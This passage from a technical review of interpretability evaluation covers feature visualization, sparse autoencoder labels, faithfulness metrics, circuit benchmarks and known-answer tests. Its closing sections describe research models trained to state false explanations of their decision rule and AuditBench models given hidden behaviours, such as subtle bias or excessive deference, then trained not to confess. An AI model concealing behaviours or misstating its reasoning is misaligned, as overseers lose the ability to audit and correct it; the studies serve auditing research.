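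Like the impossibility theorems for attribution, this is a worst-case result, and the problem may be less severe in real units. The dataset images that activate a unit most strongly also show only extremes, so they have the same limitation. But a dataset search can easily be extended to include images from the whole range of activations, which would distinguish the two units above.

### Newer methods for making pictures

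*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) describes its method as feature visualization. The method adjusts an image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as those from a set of real images, rather than maximizing an activation. For a unit inside the network, the real images are the patches that activate the unit most. The method also weights activations by their relevance to the unit, which it calculates with layer-wise relevance propagation.

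For an output class, the standard version creates a picture by matching the activations of random photographs with that label in earlier layers. It does not use the class's output unit, so replacing that unit's weights with random numbers would leave the picture unchanged. The picture therefore cannot show what the unit responds to. A variant that includes relevance scores avoids this problem.

Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to judge the visualizations, and VITAL did better than the older methods in all three parts of the study. One part was circular because participants rated how closely the visualizations of inner units resembled the patches that activated those units most, and VITAL imitates such patches. A program that copied the patches would have received a perfect score. The part in which people described class pictures in their own words is better evidence that the pictures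 are recognizable, but not that they explain the output units.

Zhou and colleagues implemented their weighted sampling with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, their method slightly adjusts the image to increase the chosen feature's activation. They tested it on 100 features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder trained on the vision model DINOv3. Four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared meaning. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for a form of activation maximization and 1.95 for a method that searches for prompts.

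All three methods activated the features about equally strongly, so the new method didn't make images clearer by activating the features less. But the raters didn't see natural images, so the study doesn't show whether synthesized images now work as well. A clear shared meaning could also be wrong. To test it, people would have to predict the feature's activation on new images, as in the earlier experiments.

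### Circular checks of labels

Sparse autoencoders have too many features for people to inspect one at a time, so researchers usually rely on automatic labels. If a label is based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly, researchers cannot use those same examples to confirm it.

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of 100,000 photographs, and the 20 strongest all show red cars. A language model labels the feature "red car", and the label fits all 20 photographs. That shows only that the language model described them correctly. Suppose also that just 300 of the 1,000 photographs show red cars, while the whole dataset contains 600. The label's precision, the share of active photographs that it fits, is .30. Its recall, the share of red cars that activate the feature, is .50. The F1 score combines the two:

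F1 = 2 × .30 × .50 / (.30 + .50) = .375

The label therefore poorly describes the feature as a whole, which may respond to red objects in general. Testing the label on new photographs from the whole range of activations would reveal this. Including red cars that don't activate the feature would also help, since a check limited to active examples can't measure recall. Finding the same feature under every random seed doesn't show that its label is correct.

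Even new photographs cannot separate properties that always occur together. If every dog in the dataset is on grass, the labels "dog" and "grass" will fit equally well. To tell them apart, researchers have to change one property while keeping the other fixed.

### Comparing features with human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues combined both kinds of test in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). They trained autoencoders on activations from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. The images came from a set of bird photographs in which people had annotated 312 attributes, such as belly pattern, and from COCO, a set of everyday scenes labeled for 80 kinds of object.

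The matching score treats each feature as on or off. For each attribute, a program first picks the feature that best matches the human annotations, then adds features that cover cases the first one missed. It usually stops at three features. The attribute counts as detected if any of these features is on, and the score is the F1 between the detections and the annotations. Using several features makes sense because an autoencoder may split one concept among them.

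For the second test, an image generator edited photographs to change one thing at a time, for example from a solid to a striped belly. After checks, there were 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes with one kind of object removed. The perturbation score is

change in features matched to the added attribute − change in features matched to the removed attribute

Suppose the features for "striped" switch on in a net 30 percent of pairs and those for "solid" switch off in a net 20 percent. The score is .30 − (−.20) = .50. The edited images were not used to choose the features, so this test is not circular. Klotz and colleagues also checked discriminant validity and found that features matched to unedited attributes remained stable.

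They then compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. The table gives the results with CLIP for the new scores and three existing ones.

| Score | What it measures | Does it separate trained from untrained autoencoders? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | Fit with human annotations | Yes |
| Perturbation score | Response to a single edit | Yes, with scores near zero for untrained ones |
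| MonoSemanticity | Similarity of the images that activate a feature | Hardly |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score | How well a predictor links features to attributes | Only on everyday scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether similar images stay close together | No, untrained ones score higher |

The two monosemanticity scores were designed for individual features, but Klotz and colleagues averaged them over whole autoencoders. The result means that a high average is not evidence that training has produced meaningful features. The scores may still be useful for comparing features within one autoencoder.

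These tests can only match features to things that were annotated, so a feature that represents something real but unannotated would have no match. The edits are also imperfect. When the researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that their automatic filter had accepted, they rejected 10.7 percent.

### Whether the scores agree

The matching and perturbation scores both passed the test with untrained autoencoders, but they don't always agree. Across types and sizes of autoencoder, the two scores correlated positively for birds. For everyday scenes, the correlation was near zero when several features could match an object, and negative when only one could. One type of autoencoder, TopK, matched the bird annotations better as it grew to 2,048 features, but its perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger autoencoder has more features, so it is more likely to contain some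 that correlate with an attribute but don't respond when only that attribute changes.

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two scores for each of 65,536 features of an autoencoder trained on CLIP. An automatic tool labeled each feature from a fixed list of 1,197 concepts. The first score measures how well the label matches the feature's activations across many images. For the second, the steering score, they gave a language model a blank white image, set the feature to a large value, and asked the model to name what it saw in one word. This score measures how close that word is in meaning to the label. We call a score "high" if it is above the average and "low" if it is below.

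| | Low steering score | High steering score |
|---|---|---|
| High label score | 19.87% | 18.84% |
| Low label score | 36.26% | 25.03% |

In total, 38.71 percent of features have a high label score and 43.87 percent have a high steering score. If the two scores were unrelated, we would expect 17.0 percent of features (.3871 × .4387) to be high on both, and the actual figure is only slightly higher. The correlation between the two high-or-low classifications is about .08. Splitting scores at the average discards information, so the original scores may correlate more strongly. Still, both scores use the same label, which should have made them more alike.

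Both scores can be right even when their correlation is low, because a feature, like a probe, can detect something that the network hardly uses. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes a similar case in an image generator. Synthesized images and dataset examples both showed that one feature responded to human figures, but steering with it mostly produced plain grey-blue images. A study should report labels and steering results separately, because labels describe what activates a feature and steering tests how the feature affects the output.

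The usual automatic interpretability score is yet another measure, in which a language model uses a label to predict activations. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, this score barely separated fully trained autoencoders from partly random ones.

### Distinct methods and their relation to attribution

The evidence supports treating some of these methods as variants and others as separate measures:

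| Pair | Relation |
|---|---|
| Activation maximization with different regularizers | One family with different settings; the pictures can differ greatly |
| Activation maximization and the strongest dataset examples | Different target quantities; photographs helped people more in one prediction task but not in another |
| Activation maximization and VITAL | Different target quantities under the name "feature visualization" |
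| Strongest dataset examples and a label written from them | The same evidence in another form, plus a guess |
| Label score and steering score | Different target quantities; almost unrelated in the one large comparison here |

Feature visualization and attribution can both use the same gradient. The first step of activation maximization adds a multiple of the unit's gradient to the starting image, and that gradient is also the simplest attribution score for the unit on that image. For the unit 3a + b, the best image under the penalty on large values was (3, 1), which is also the gradient. In a nonlinear network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the final image can look nothing like a heatmap of the first step.

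Feature visualization and attribution are also used to answer different questions. A visualization of the pneumonia output might contain a metal marker, which would suggest that markers can raise the score. It wouldn't show whether the marker affected the score of a particular patient's X-ray. An attribution heatmap of that X-ray is meant to estimate this effect, but it wouldn't show what else could produce a high score. Olah and colleagues note that some earlier papers used "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

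If a visualization and a heatmap both point to the marker, their agreement is stronger evidence when they come from activation maximization and occlusion than when they come from VITAL and layer-wise relevance propagation. For an inner unit, VITAL uses the same relevance scores as the heatmap to select the activations to match, so an error in those scores could put the marker in both pictures.

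## Checking whether faithfulness scores measure one thing

Researchers usually rank attribution methods by faithfulness, but they measure it with many different scores, which can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show this for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, three established scores. The choice of score therefore partly determines which method ranks highest. We call faithfulness scores "metrics" below to avoid confusion with attribution scores.

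### How the main metrics work

Suppose a simplified pneumonia classifier responds to three things in an X-ray: the metal marker, a shadow on the lung, and fluid at the base of the lung. Each is 1 when visible and 0 when covered, and the output is

output = 0.1 + 0.3 × marker + 0.5 × shadow × fluid

With all three visible, the output is 0.9. Occlusion gives the marker, shadow and fluid scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5. Shapley divides the interaction equally and gives 0.3, 0.25 and 0.25. The marker therefore ranks last under occlusion and first under Shapley.

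A deletion curve tests a ranking by removing features in order, most important first, and recording the output after each step. A faster fall is better. The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = sum of the drops from the original output after each step / (number of steps + 1)

The Shapley ranking removes the marker, then the shadow, then the fluid, so the drops are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8, and the AOPC is 1.9/4 = 0.475. An insertion curve starts from a blank input and restores the features, most important first, so a faster rise is better.

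Sufficiency and comprehensiveness come from research on text, where an explanation is often a selected set of words:

comprehensiveness = output for the full input − output without the selected features  
sufficiency = output for the full input − output for the selected features alone

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good, although the name "sufficiency" suggests that higher is better. Comprehensiveness is based on a single point of the deletion curve, and sufficiency on a single point of the insertion curve.

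Infidelity tests whether the attribution scores φ predict the effect of a change to the input:

infidelity = average of (Σ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here I is the amount subtracted from each feature, drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses. The simplest form of faithfulness correlation removes one feature at a time and correlates the drops in output with the attribution scores.

The table shows these metrics for the simplified classifier. Occlusion and Shapley each give the shadow and fluid equal scores, so we break the tie by removing or restoring the shadow first. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, we select only the top feature.

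| Metric | Better if | Occlusion | Shapley | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (AOPC) | High | 0.45 | 0.475 | Shapley |
| Insertion (average output) | High | 0.53 | 0.57 | Shapley |
| Comprehensiveness | High | 0.5 | 0.3 | Occlusion |
| Sufficiency | Low | 0.8 | 0.5 | Shapley |
| Infidelity, removing one feature | Low | 0 | 0.04 | Occlusion |
| Infidelity, removing all three | Low | 0.25 | 0 | Shapley |
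| Faithfulness correlation | High | 1 | −1 | Occlusion |

Both methods give correct results, because occlusion measures the effect of removing one feature and Shapley values divide the effect of removing all the features among them.

The best-known retraining metric, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes the features that a method ranks highest from every training image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. It evaluates a method as a whole and cannot grade a single heatmap. It can also penalize a correct attribution. In the earlier example of a duplicated spreadsheet column, the model reads only the first copy. If a method correctly ranks that copy highest and ROAR removes it, the new model can learn to use the second copy, and accuracy doesn't fall. A method that credits both copies would score better if ROAR removed two columns, although the original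 model never used the second.

### How the replacement value enters

All these metrics depend on how features are removed. Suppose we cover the shadow with a grey patch, and the classifier responds to the patch as if it were half a shadow. Covering the shadow now lowers the output by only 0.25, less than the 0.3 for the marker, so Shapley gets the better comprehensiveness score too. In text, deleting words leaves fragments that may never have appeared in the model's training data. Retraining lets the new network adapt to the replacement value, but then the test no longer evaluates the original network.

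Infidelity depends on the choice of I, which can be a full removal or a little noise. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) computes infidelity with random noise of 0.2 standard deviations, but computes faithfulness correlation by replacing 30 percent of the features with their training averages, so the first score tests small changes and the second tests large ones. In the earlier example of 1 − e^(−5x), the gradient would do better on infidelity with a little noise, because it is a good guide to small changes. Integrated gradients would do better with full removal, because its score correctly predicts the effect of setting x to zero.

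### The psychometric tests of 2019

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied the reliability tests of psychology directly to these metrics. In their analogy, the network is the person taking the tests, each attribution method is a test, each image is a rater who administers all the tests, and the metric does the scoring. They used three measures:

| Measure | Question | Statistic | Values found |
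|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater reliability | Do different images rank the methods in the same order? | Krippendorff's α | 0.04 to 0.48 |
| Inter-method reliability | Do different methods score well on the same images? | Average rank correlation between methods | 0.13 to 0.67 |
| Internal consistency | Do different metrics agree about which heatmaps from one method are good? | Rank correlation between metrics | −0.22 to 0.77 |

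Krippendorff's α is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

The study by Tomsett and colleagues is now dated. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on one small network, which had 86 percent accuracy on 10,000 tiny test photographs. They measured faithfulness correlation and AOPC, removing pixels either from the most important down or from the least important up, and replaced the removed pixels with either the dataset average or random colours. They presented the results as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general finding.

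Changing only the value that replaced removed pixels changed which attribution method scored best. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input scored best with average replacement, and SHAP scored best with random colours. Even for a single attribution method, the AOPC values with the two replacements correlated only .58 to .77 across images. The correlations between AOPC and the faithfulness correlation score ranged from .00 to .34.

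Faithful heatmaps should also score well when the least important pixels are removed first, because the output should hardly change at the beginning. But in this test gradient times input ranked last, and the edge detector was among the best. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the average removes little information. The edge detector ignores the network, so its high ranking shows a problem with the metric's validity that testing more images won't solve.

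Some of the correlations are hard to interpret, such as the .77 between SHAP's AOPC values from the two removal orders. High values are better when the most important pixels are removed first, but low values are better when the least important go first, and the study doesn't mention reversing the sign to account for this. If the sign wasn't reversed, the images on which SHAP did well by one test were mostly those on which it did badly by the other. One possible reason is that the network's output falls easily on some images, whichever pixels are removed.

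A low α also matters less if we only want to know which method is best on average. Excluding the edge detector, α was .13 for AOPC over 100 steps with random colours. If we treat that as the reliability of one image's ranking, the Spearman–Brown formula gives about .94 for the average over 100 images. The average ranking could therefore be stable but of little use for deciding which heatmap to trust for a particular image, as a doctor looking at one X-ray must do.

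### Later tests of the metrics

In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) repeated the first two tests on larger networks and with a different kind of metric. They arranged four photographs in a square, two of them from the class being explained, and measured how much of a heatmap's positive attribution fell on those two and how much of its negative attribution fell on the others. This metric doesn't require removing parts of the image, but it assumes that the evidence for a class lies in the photographs of that class.

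They adapted seven metrics from the evaluation of classifiers. Two are duplicates, since the false-negative rate is 1 minus sensitivity and the false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity. On photographs from 1,000 classes, α for the four methods that give both positive and negative scores ranged from .49 to .85 with one network and from .52 to .67 with the other. These values are better than those from 2019.

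However, one of the highest values, an α of .98, came from ranking the methods by sensitivity on two similar-looking breeds of mountain dog, even though the heatmaps could hardly separate the breeds. Sensitivity here is the share of the attribution on the correct photographs that is positive. A method that rarely gives negative scores will therefore do well on every image, and one of the four methods rarely gave them. The near-perfect reliability probably reflects this tendency, which is method variance, rather than how well the methods explain the network. Fresz and colleagues compared the metrics only by eye and found that the metrics usually ranked the methods differently.

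Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that nobody can check a metric's validity without knowing the correct explanation, so they test for two failures instead. Their tool, MetaQuantus, first makes changes to the input or the network that are too small to affect the prediction, which should barely change a good metric's scores, and then makes disruptive changes, which should change them a lot. They motivate these tests with an example in which one faithfulness metric ranks the plain gradient first of three methods and another ranks it last.

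A metric that fails either test is suspect, but passing both is weak evidence that it measures faithfulness. For example, a metric could ignore the explanation and report only the network's confidence in its prediction. Small changes would barely affect this score and randomizing the network would change it, so it could pass both tests.

More recent data show that some metrics do agree. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, correlated the method rankings produced by different metrics over all its datasets, models and settings. AOPC, faithfulness correlation, sufficiency and two others correlated strongly with one another. Two metrics, apparently infidelity and monotonicity, correlated with none of the rest. Those two also failed to distinguish reliably between attribution methods, so noise may partly explain their lack of correlation with the others.

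This doesn't contradict the weak correlation that Tomsett and colleagues found between AOPC and faithfulness correlation in 2019. They tested whether the two metrics agree about which images a method explains well, while *DocXEval* tested whether they agree about which methods are best. As with the matrix of classifiers and images, agreement on one doesn't imply agreement on the other.

### More than 400 metrics in 41 groups

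The most thorough attempt to organize the metrics is *Unifying VXAI*, a review by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They read 866 papers in full, kept the 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one, and found more than 400 metrics. They reduced these to 41 groups. Of these groups, 18 are entirely about fidelity (their word for faithfulness) and 3 are partly about it. The others cover qualities such as brevity, stability and speed.

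They group metrics together if the procedures are similar and, in their judgment, measure the same underlying property. Differences in settings or datasets don't justify a separate group. They treat the replacement value as one of these settings, although they warn that it can significantly affect the results. The options they list include zeros, averages, noise, blurring, and values taken from similar examples or from examples of another class.

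Dembinsky and colleagues excluded four more metrics as flawed or unrelated to any of the qualities they were reviewing. One gives a heatmap a higher score for resembling the input, so an edge detector would score well. Another uses word scores to sort documents with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Like the test Pirie and colleagues used for AGREE, it measures usefulness, not faithfulness. The other two concern counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that change the model's prediction. One counts how many different features the counterfactuals alter, and the other measures how independent those features are.

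The review groups metrics by concept, not by measured correlation, and leaves to future work which ones agree in practice. The evidence above suggests that some of its groups contain metrics that disagree. The largest group about fidelity alone, with 75 sources, contains deletion, insertion, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The review treats removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important pixels first as two versions of one metric, yet in 2019 the former ranked gradient times input best and the latter ranked it worst. A second group contains both infidelity and faithfulness correlation. In *DocXEval*, faithfulness correlation apparently did not agree with infidelity, but it agreed strongly with AOPC, which is in the first group.

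The 41 groups are therefore a good index of procedures, and anyone inventing a new metric should first check them for an existing one. But the number of groups is not the number of things the metrics measure, because some groups contain a jingle, and a strong correlation between metrics in different groups might point to a jangle.

### Faithfulness scores for circuits

The usual faithfulness test for a circuit ablates everything outside it by overwriting activations, then measures the share of the full model's performance that remains. This measures the sufficiency of components instead of words. The necessity score introduced earlier, which is measured by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest running, corresponds to comprehensiveness.

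The replacement value matters here for the same reason. Suppose the output that favours the correct answer is h × k, where h is the proposed circuit and k is a component outside it. On every prompt h is 1, while k is 4 on short prompts and 6 on long ones. For a short prompt, the full model's output is 4, and the circuit's score depends on how we ablate k:

| Replacement for k | Output with only the circuit intact | Share of the full output |
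|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0% |
| Average over all prompts | 5 | 125% |
| Value from another short prompt | 4 | 100% |

The same circuit looks useless, perfect, or better than the full model, depending on the ablation. Setting an activation to zero removes a signal that is always present in normal use, so the circuit has to work without it. Replacing the activation with its value from another short prompt keeps that signal, including the information that the prompt is short. The choice of ablation therefore determines how much of the behaviour the circuit has to explain, and a report of "100 percent faithful" is incomplete unless the researcher names the ablation.

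Averaging over prompts can hide the problem. With the average replacement, the circuit's output is 5 on every prompt. If half the prompts are short and half are long, the full model's average output is also 5, so a score computed from the averages would be 100 percent even though the circuit's output is wrong on every prompt. A high score also doesn't show that a circuit is the only explanation. The two date-range circuits were equally successful but had only 3 edges in common.

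### Optimizing for the metric

Another problem arises when a method optimizes the same quantity later used to evaluate it. In the simplified classifier, occlusion was guaranteed a perfect faithfulness correlation because the method and the metric both remove one feature at a time and measure the drop. Extremal perturbation, another attribution method, searches for the set of pixels that maximizes the class score, which gives it an advantage on insertion and sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues cite DeepFaith, a framework that uses ten faithfulness metrics to train an explainer. High scores on those metrics would show that the training worked, but would be poor evidence of faithfulness in any wider sense. Dembinsky and colleagues raise the same concern about counterfactuals and surrogate models, whose developers often build the evaluation metrics into the objective.

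One reply is that a metric only has to be valid for a declared purpose. If a hospital wants to know how far the pneumonia output falls when a grey patch covers the marker, occlusion with a grey patch measures this by definition, and it would be odd to object that it was designed to do so. Shanklin and colleagues defend a version of this view. They regard "faithfulness" as a shared requirement that is incomplete until someone specifies which inputs to compare, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. The setting can justify some of these choices.

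Shanklin and colleagues use consumer credit as their example. American lenders that refuse a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and one bank has proposed selecting these by their average contribution under a single-baseline version of Shapley. The paper finds that the legal setting supports some of the choices in this procedure but leaves others open. The choice of baseline, for example, can change which reasons the applicant is given, because the main reasons an applicant did worse than the average applicant may not be the reasons they did worse than someone who was barely approved.

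We think the reply is right, but once the hospital has declared its purpose, a high value supports only a claim about grey patches. To conclude that the classifier relies on the marker in general, the hospital needs a test that the method wasn't built to pass, such as replacing the marker with tissue from another X-ray or trying the method on a network with a planted answer.

A metric's declared purpose also needs its own evidence. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether an image classifier's predictions were correct. On everyday photographs, average accuracy was 72.4 percent for people who saw only the classifier's confidence, 72.6 and 73.9 percent for those who also saw heatmaps from one of two attribution methods, and 76.1 percent for those who saw three similar training images instead of a heatmap. Three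 common automatic metrics, which check whether a heatmap falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object, correlated poorly with people's accuracy. These metrics measure location rather than faithfulness, but the same check applies to any metric meant to help people catch a model's mistakes.

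## Testing methods on models whose answer is known

Researchers have three main ways to get the independent answer that criterion validity requires. They can generate the data themselves, so that they know which features carry information; build or train a model to contain a known mechanism; or give a model a hidden behaviour and ask an auditor to find it.

### Synthetic data and the suppressor problem

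Whoever generates a dataset knows which features are related to the target, so synthetic data seems to provide the simplest answer key. But a model may need a feature that is unrelated to the target. Let s be the signal to predict and n be independent noise, and let the two features be

x₁ = s + n  
x₂ = n

The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. The feature x₂ is a suppressor, meaning that it carries no information about s on its own, but the model needs it to cancel the noise in x₁.

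If s = 1 and n = 4, the input is (5, 4) and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley all give (5, −4), so the score for x₂ is four times the size of the output. Conditional Shapley also gives x₂ a nonzero score. If s and n are normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance, the best guess of the output from x₁ = 5 alone is 2.5, and the scores are (1.75, −0.75).

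Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, use an almost identical example. They consider such scores a failure because people use attribution to learn which features are related to the target. In one case, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good model corrects for age. A doctor who sees a high score for age might then wrongly reject the model or announce a new risk factor.

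The scores do, however, describe the model correctly, because raising x₂ by 1 while x₁ stays fixed lowers the output by 1. Haufe and colleagues reply that this change is impossible in the process that generated the data, where more noise would raise both features and leave the output unchanged. They are right about the noise, but a faulty sensor could change x₂ alone, and an auditor would want to know that the prediction would change with it.

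Methods that credit the suppressor get higher faithfulness scores. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the target is 1 or −1, x₁ is the target plus noise, and x₂, the suppressor, is only noise, which correlates with the noise in x₁. If that correlation is .80 and both noises have a standard deviation of 1, the best linear model is right about 95 percent of the time. Accuracy falls to 84 percent whether x₂ is replaced with its average or the model is retrained without it. x₂ would therefore count as important in both a deletion test and a retraining test.

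Some methods do reject suppressors. Pattern, for example, scores a feature in a linear model by its covariance with the model's output, which is zero for x₂ in the first example. Haufe and colleagues report that these methods either don't apply to non-linear models or do poorly on benchmarks with non-linear data.

Writing an answer key for synthetic data requires deciding which question the methods should answer. If the key lists only x₁, Pattern passes and integrated gradients fails, and if it lists both features, the results are reversed. The key also describes the data rather than the trained network, which may have learned to use something else. If a column is duplicated, for example, the data don't show which copy the network uses.

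### Circuits in models with a known mechanism

Building the mechanism into the model removes that last uncertainty. InterpBench is a collection of small models trained to carry out a specified computation with specified components. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes one of these models along with four ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, and one part adds questions about cities.

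The benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method scores every connection in the model, and the evaluators keep the highest-scoring ones to form circuits of increasing size. They replace everything outside each circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt and measure faithfulness:

f = (circuit's result − result with everything replaced) / (full model's result − result with everything replaced)

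The result here is how strongly the model prefers the right answer. The first summary score is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, which is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The second is the area between that curve and 1, which is lower for circuits that behave like the full model. If f is 0.5 for the smaller half of the sizes and 1 for the rest, the two scores are 0.75 and 0.25. A circuit with f = 1.5 outperforms the full model, which improves the first score and worsens the second.

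The circuit track measures faithfulness on the ordinary models and agreement with a known circuit only on the InterpBench model. On the InterpBench model, a method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The table compares the two kinds of result for indirect object identification.

| Method | How it scores connections | Distance from full model, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Match with known circuit (higher is better) |
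|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | At random | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | Replaces one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | Approximates patching with the gradient | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients on inputs | Averages gradients between two inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients on activations | Averages gradients between two sets of activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
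| Learned mask | Trains a mask over all connections together | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | Compares vectors without intervening | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Exact patching produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than chance at recovering the known circuit. Across all ten variants with both scores, including four not shown, the rank correlation between the two is about zero. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and excluding it raises the correlation to about .35. Although this is only one task and the two columns come from different models, it is a direct check of faithfulness against a known answer, and the agreement is weak.

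Mueller and colleagues rank attribution patching with integrated gradients on inputs first over all tasks and models, but versions with integrated gradients don't always beat the plain one. On Llama 3.1, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports an average distance over five tasks of 0.08 for plain attribution patching, 0.10 with integrated gradients on inputs, and 0.16 with integrated gradients on activations.

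Three teams entered eight more circuit methods in a public competition later in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that the best of them matched or slightly improved on the strongest earlier results. For example, the distance for multiple-choice questions on the language model Qwen 2.5 fell from 0.05 to 0.04. One successful method in effect selected for reliability by discarding connections whose scores changed sign between resamples of the prompts. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the summary score.

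In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues used known circuits to test faithfulness scores. They started from ten InterpBench circuits and four published circuits in ordinary language models, and made variants of equal size by swapping anywhere from one component to 75 percent of them. For each pair of circuits, they checked whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also gave the full model's answer more often on new prompts.

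On the InterpBench models, faithfulness often ranked the worse of two variants higher. This happened in 0.7 to 16.3 percent of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts, and in 8.4 to 70.2 percent when the replacements were zeros. For one of the ten models, faithfulness with zeros ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7 percent of comparisons between the known circuit and a variant, and the higher-ranked circuit gave the model's answer 61 percentage points less often on average. Among circuits that four automatic methods found in ordinary models, the worse circuit ranked higher in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of comparisons, even with activations from other prompts.

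Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the replacements, which give the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive. Restoring selected normal signals corrected 96 of 100 errors, though the researchers had picked those cases. Their criterion for the better circuit, agreement with the model's answers, is also limited because it again relies on replaced activations and because a circuit could reach the same answers by a route the model doesn't use.

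### Variables inside a model

MIB's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a variable, such as the carried one in addition. In "17 + 25", the ones digits add up to 12, so there is a one to carry, while "30 + 47" has no carry. If certain features store the carry, copying their values from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

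| Features | Position of the right answer, science questions, Gemma 2 | Continent of a city, Gemma 2 | Carried one, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 76 | 75 | 54 |
| Single neurons | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Principal components | 64 | 63 | 37 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 54 | 64 | 38 |
| Whole activation vector | 43 | 48 | 35 |

These scores are averages over layers. Distributed alignment search trains its directions to maximize the score, so its lead is partly circular, and Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point. The comparison between neurons and sparse autoencoder features is fairer because the same procedure selected both. The autoencoder features were meant to improve on neurons but did no better.

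The known answer in this track is a hypothesis about how the model works. When every method does badly, as with the carried one, the methods may have failed or the model may not carry a one. High scores are also ambiguous. In the competition, featurizers with a non-linear step raised the score for the continent variable in Llama 3.1 from 75 to about 84 percent. Arad and colleagues warn that highly flexible featurizers can learn to compute a variable that isn't in the model.

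### Planted decision rules

Researchers can be more certain of the right answer when they train a known rule into the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each copy followed its own random decision tree, which used one to four of the fields. An automated agent saw ten inputs with one copy's decisions, plus the output of at most one interpretability tool, and had to predict that copy's decisions on new inputs.

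If a model will explain its rule when asked, a tool may appear to help only because it led to better questions. To control for this, Zhong and colleagues trained some models to explain their rule correctly, some to give no explanation, and some to describe a false rule based on other fields. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
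|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching replaces the gradient in attribution patching with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. The logit lens reads a middle layer's activations as if they were the model's final prediction, and circuit tracing maps how learned features influence one another. Only the two gradient-based methods helped consistently, but asking the model for an explanation helped more than either when the explanation was true.

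Zhong and colleagues also tested discriminant validity by examining what the scores depended on. Whether the rule used a field accounted for 56 percent of the variance in relevance patching's scores and 19 percent for the gradient, but only 2 percent for the logit lens. Another 47 percent of the variance in the logit lens's scores depended on which field was being scored. The logit lens tended to give a field such as colour much the same score whether or not the model's decision depended on colour.

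### Audits of hidden behaviours

An auditor rarely has a list of ten candidate fields. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a more open-ended search on 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle bias on a particular topic or excessive deference to users. They trained each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger procedure, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

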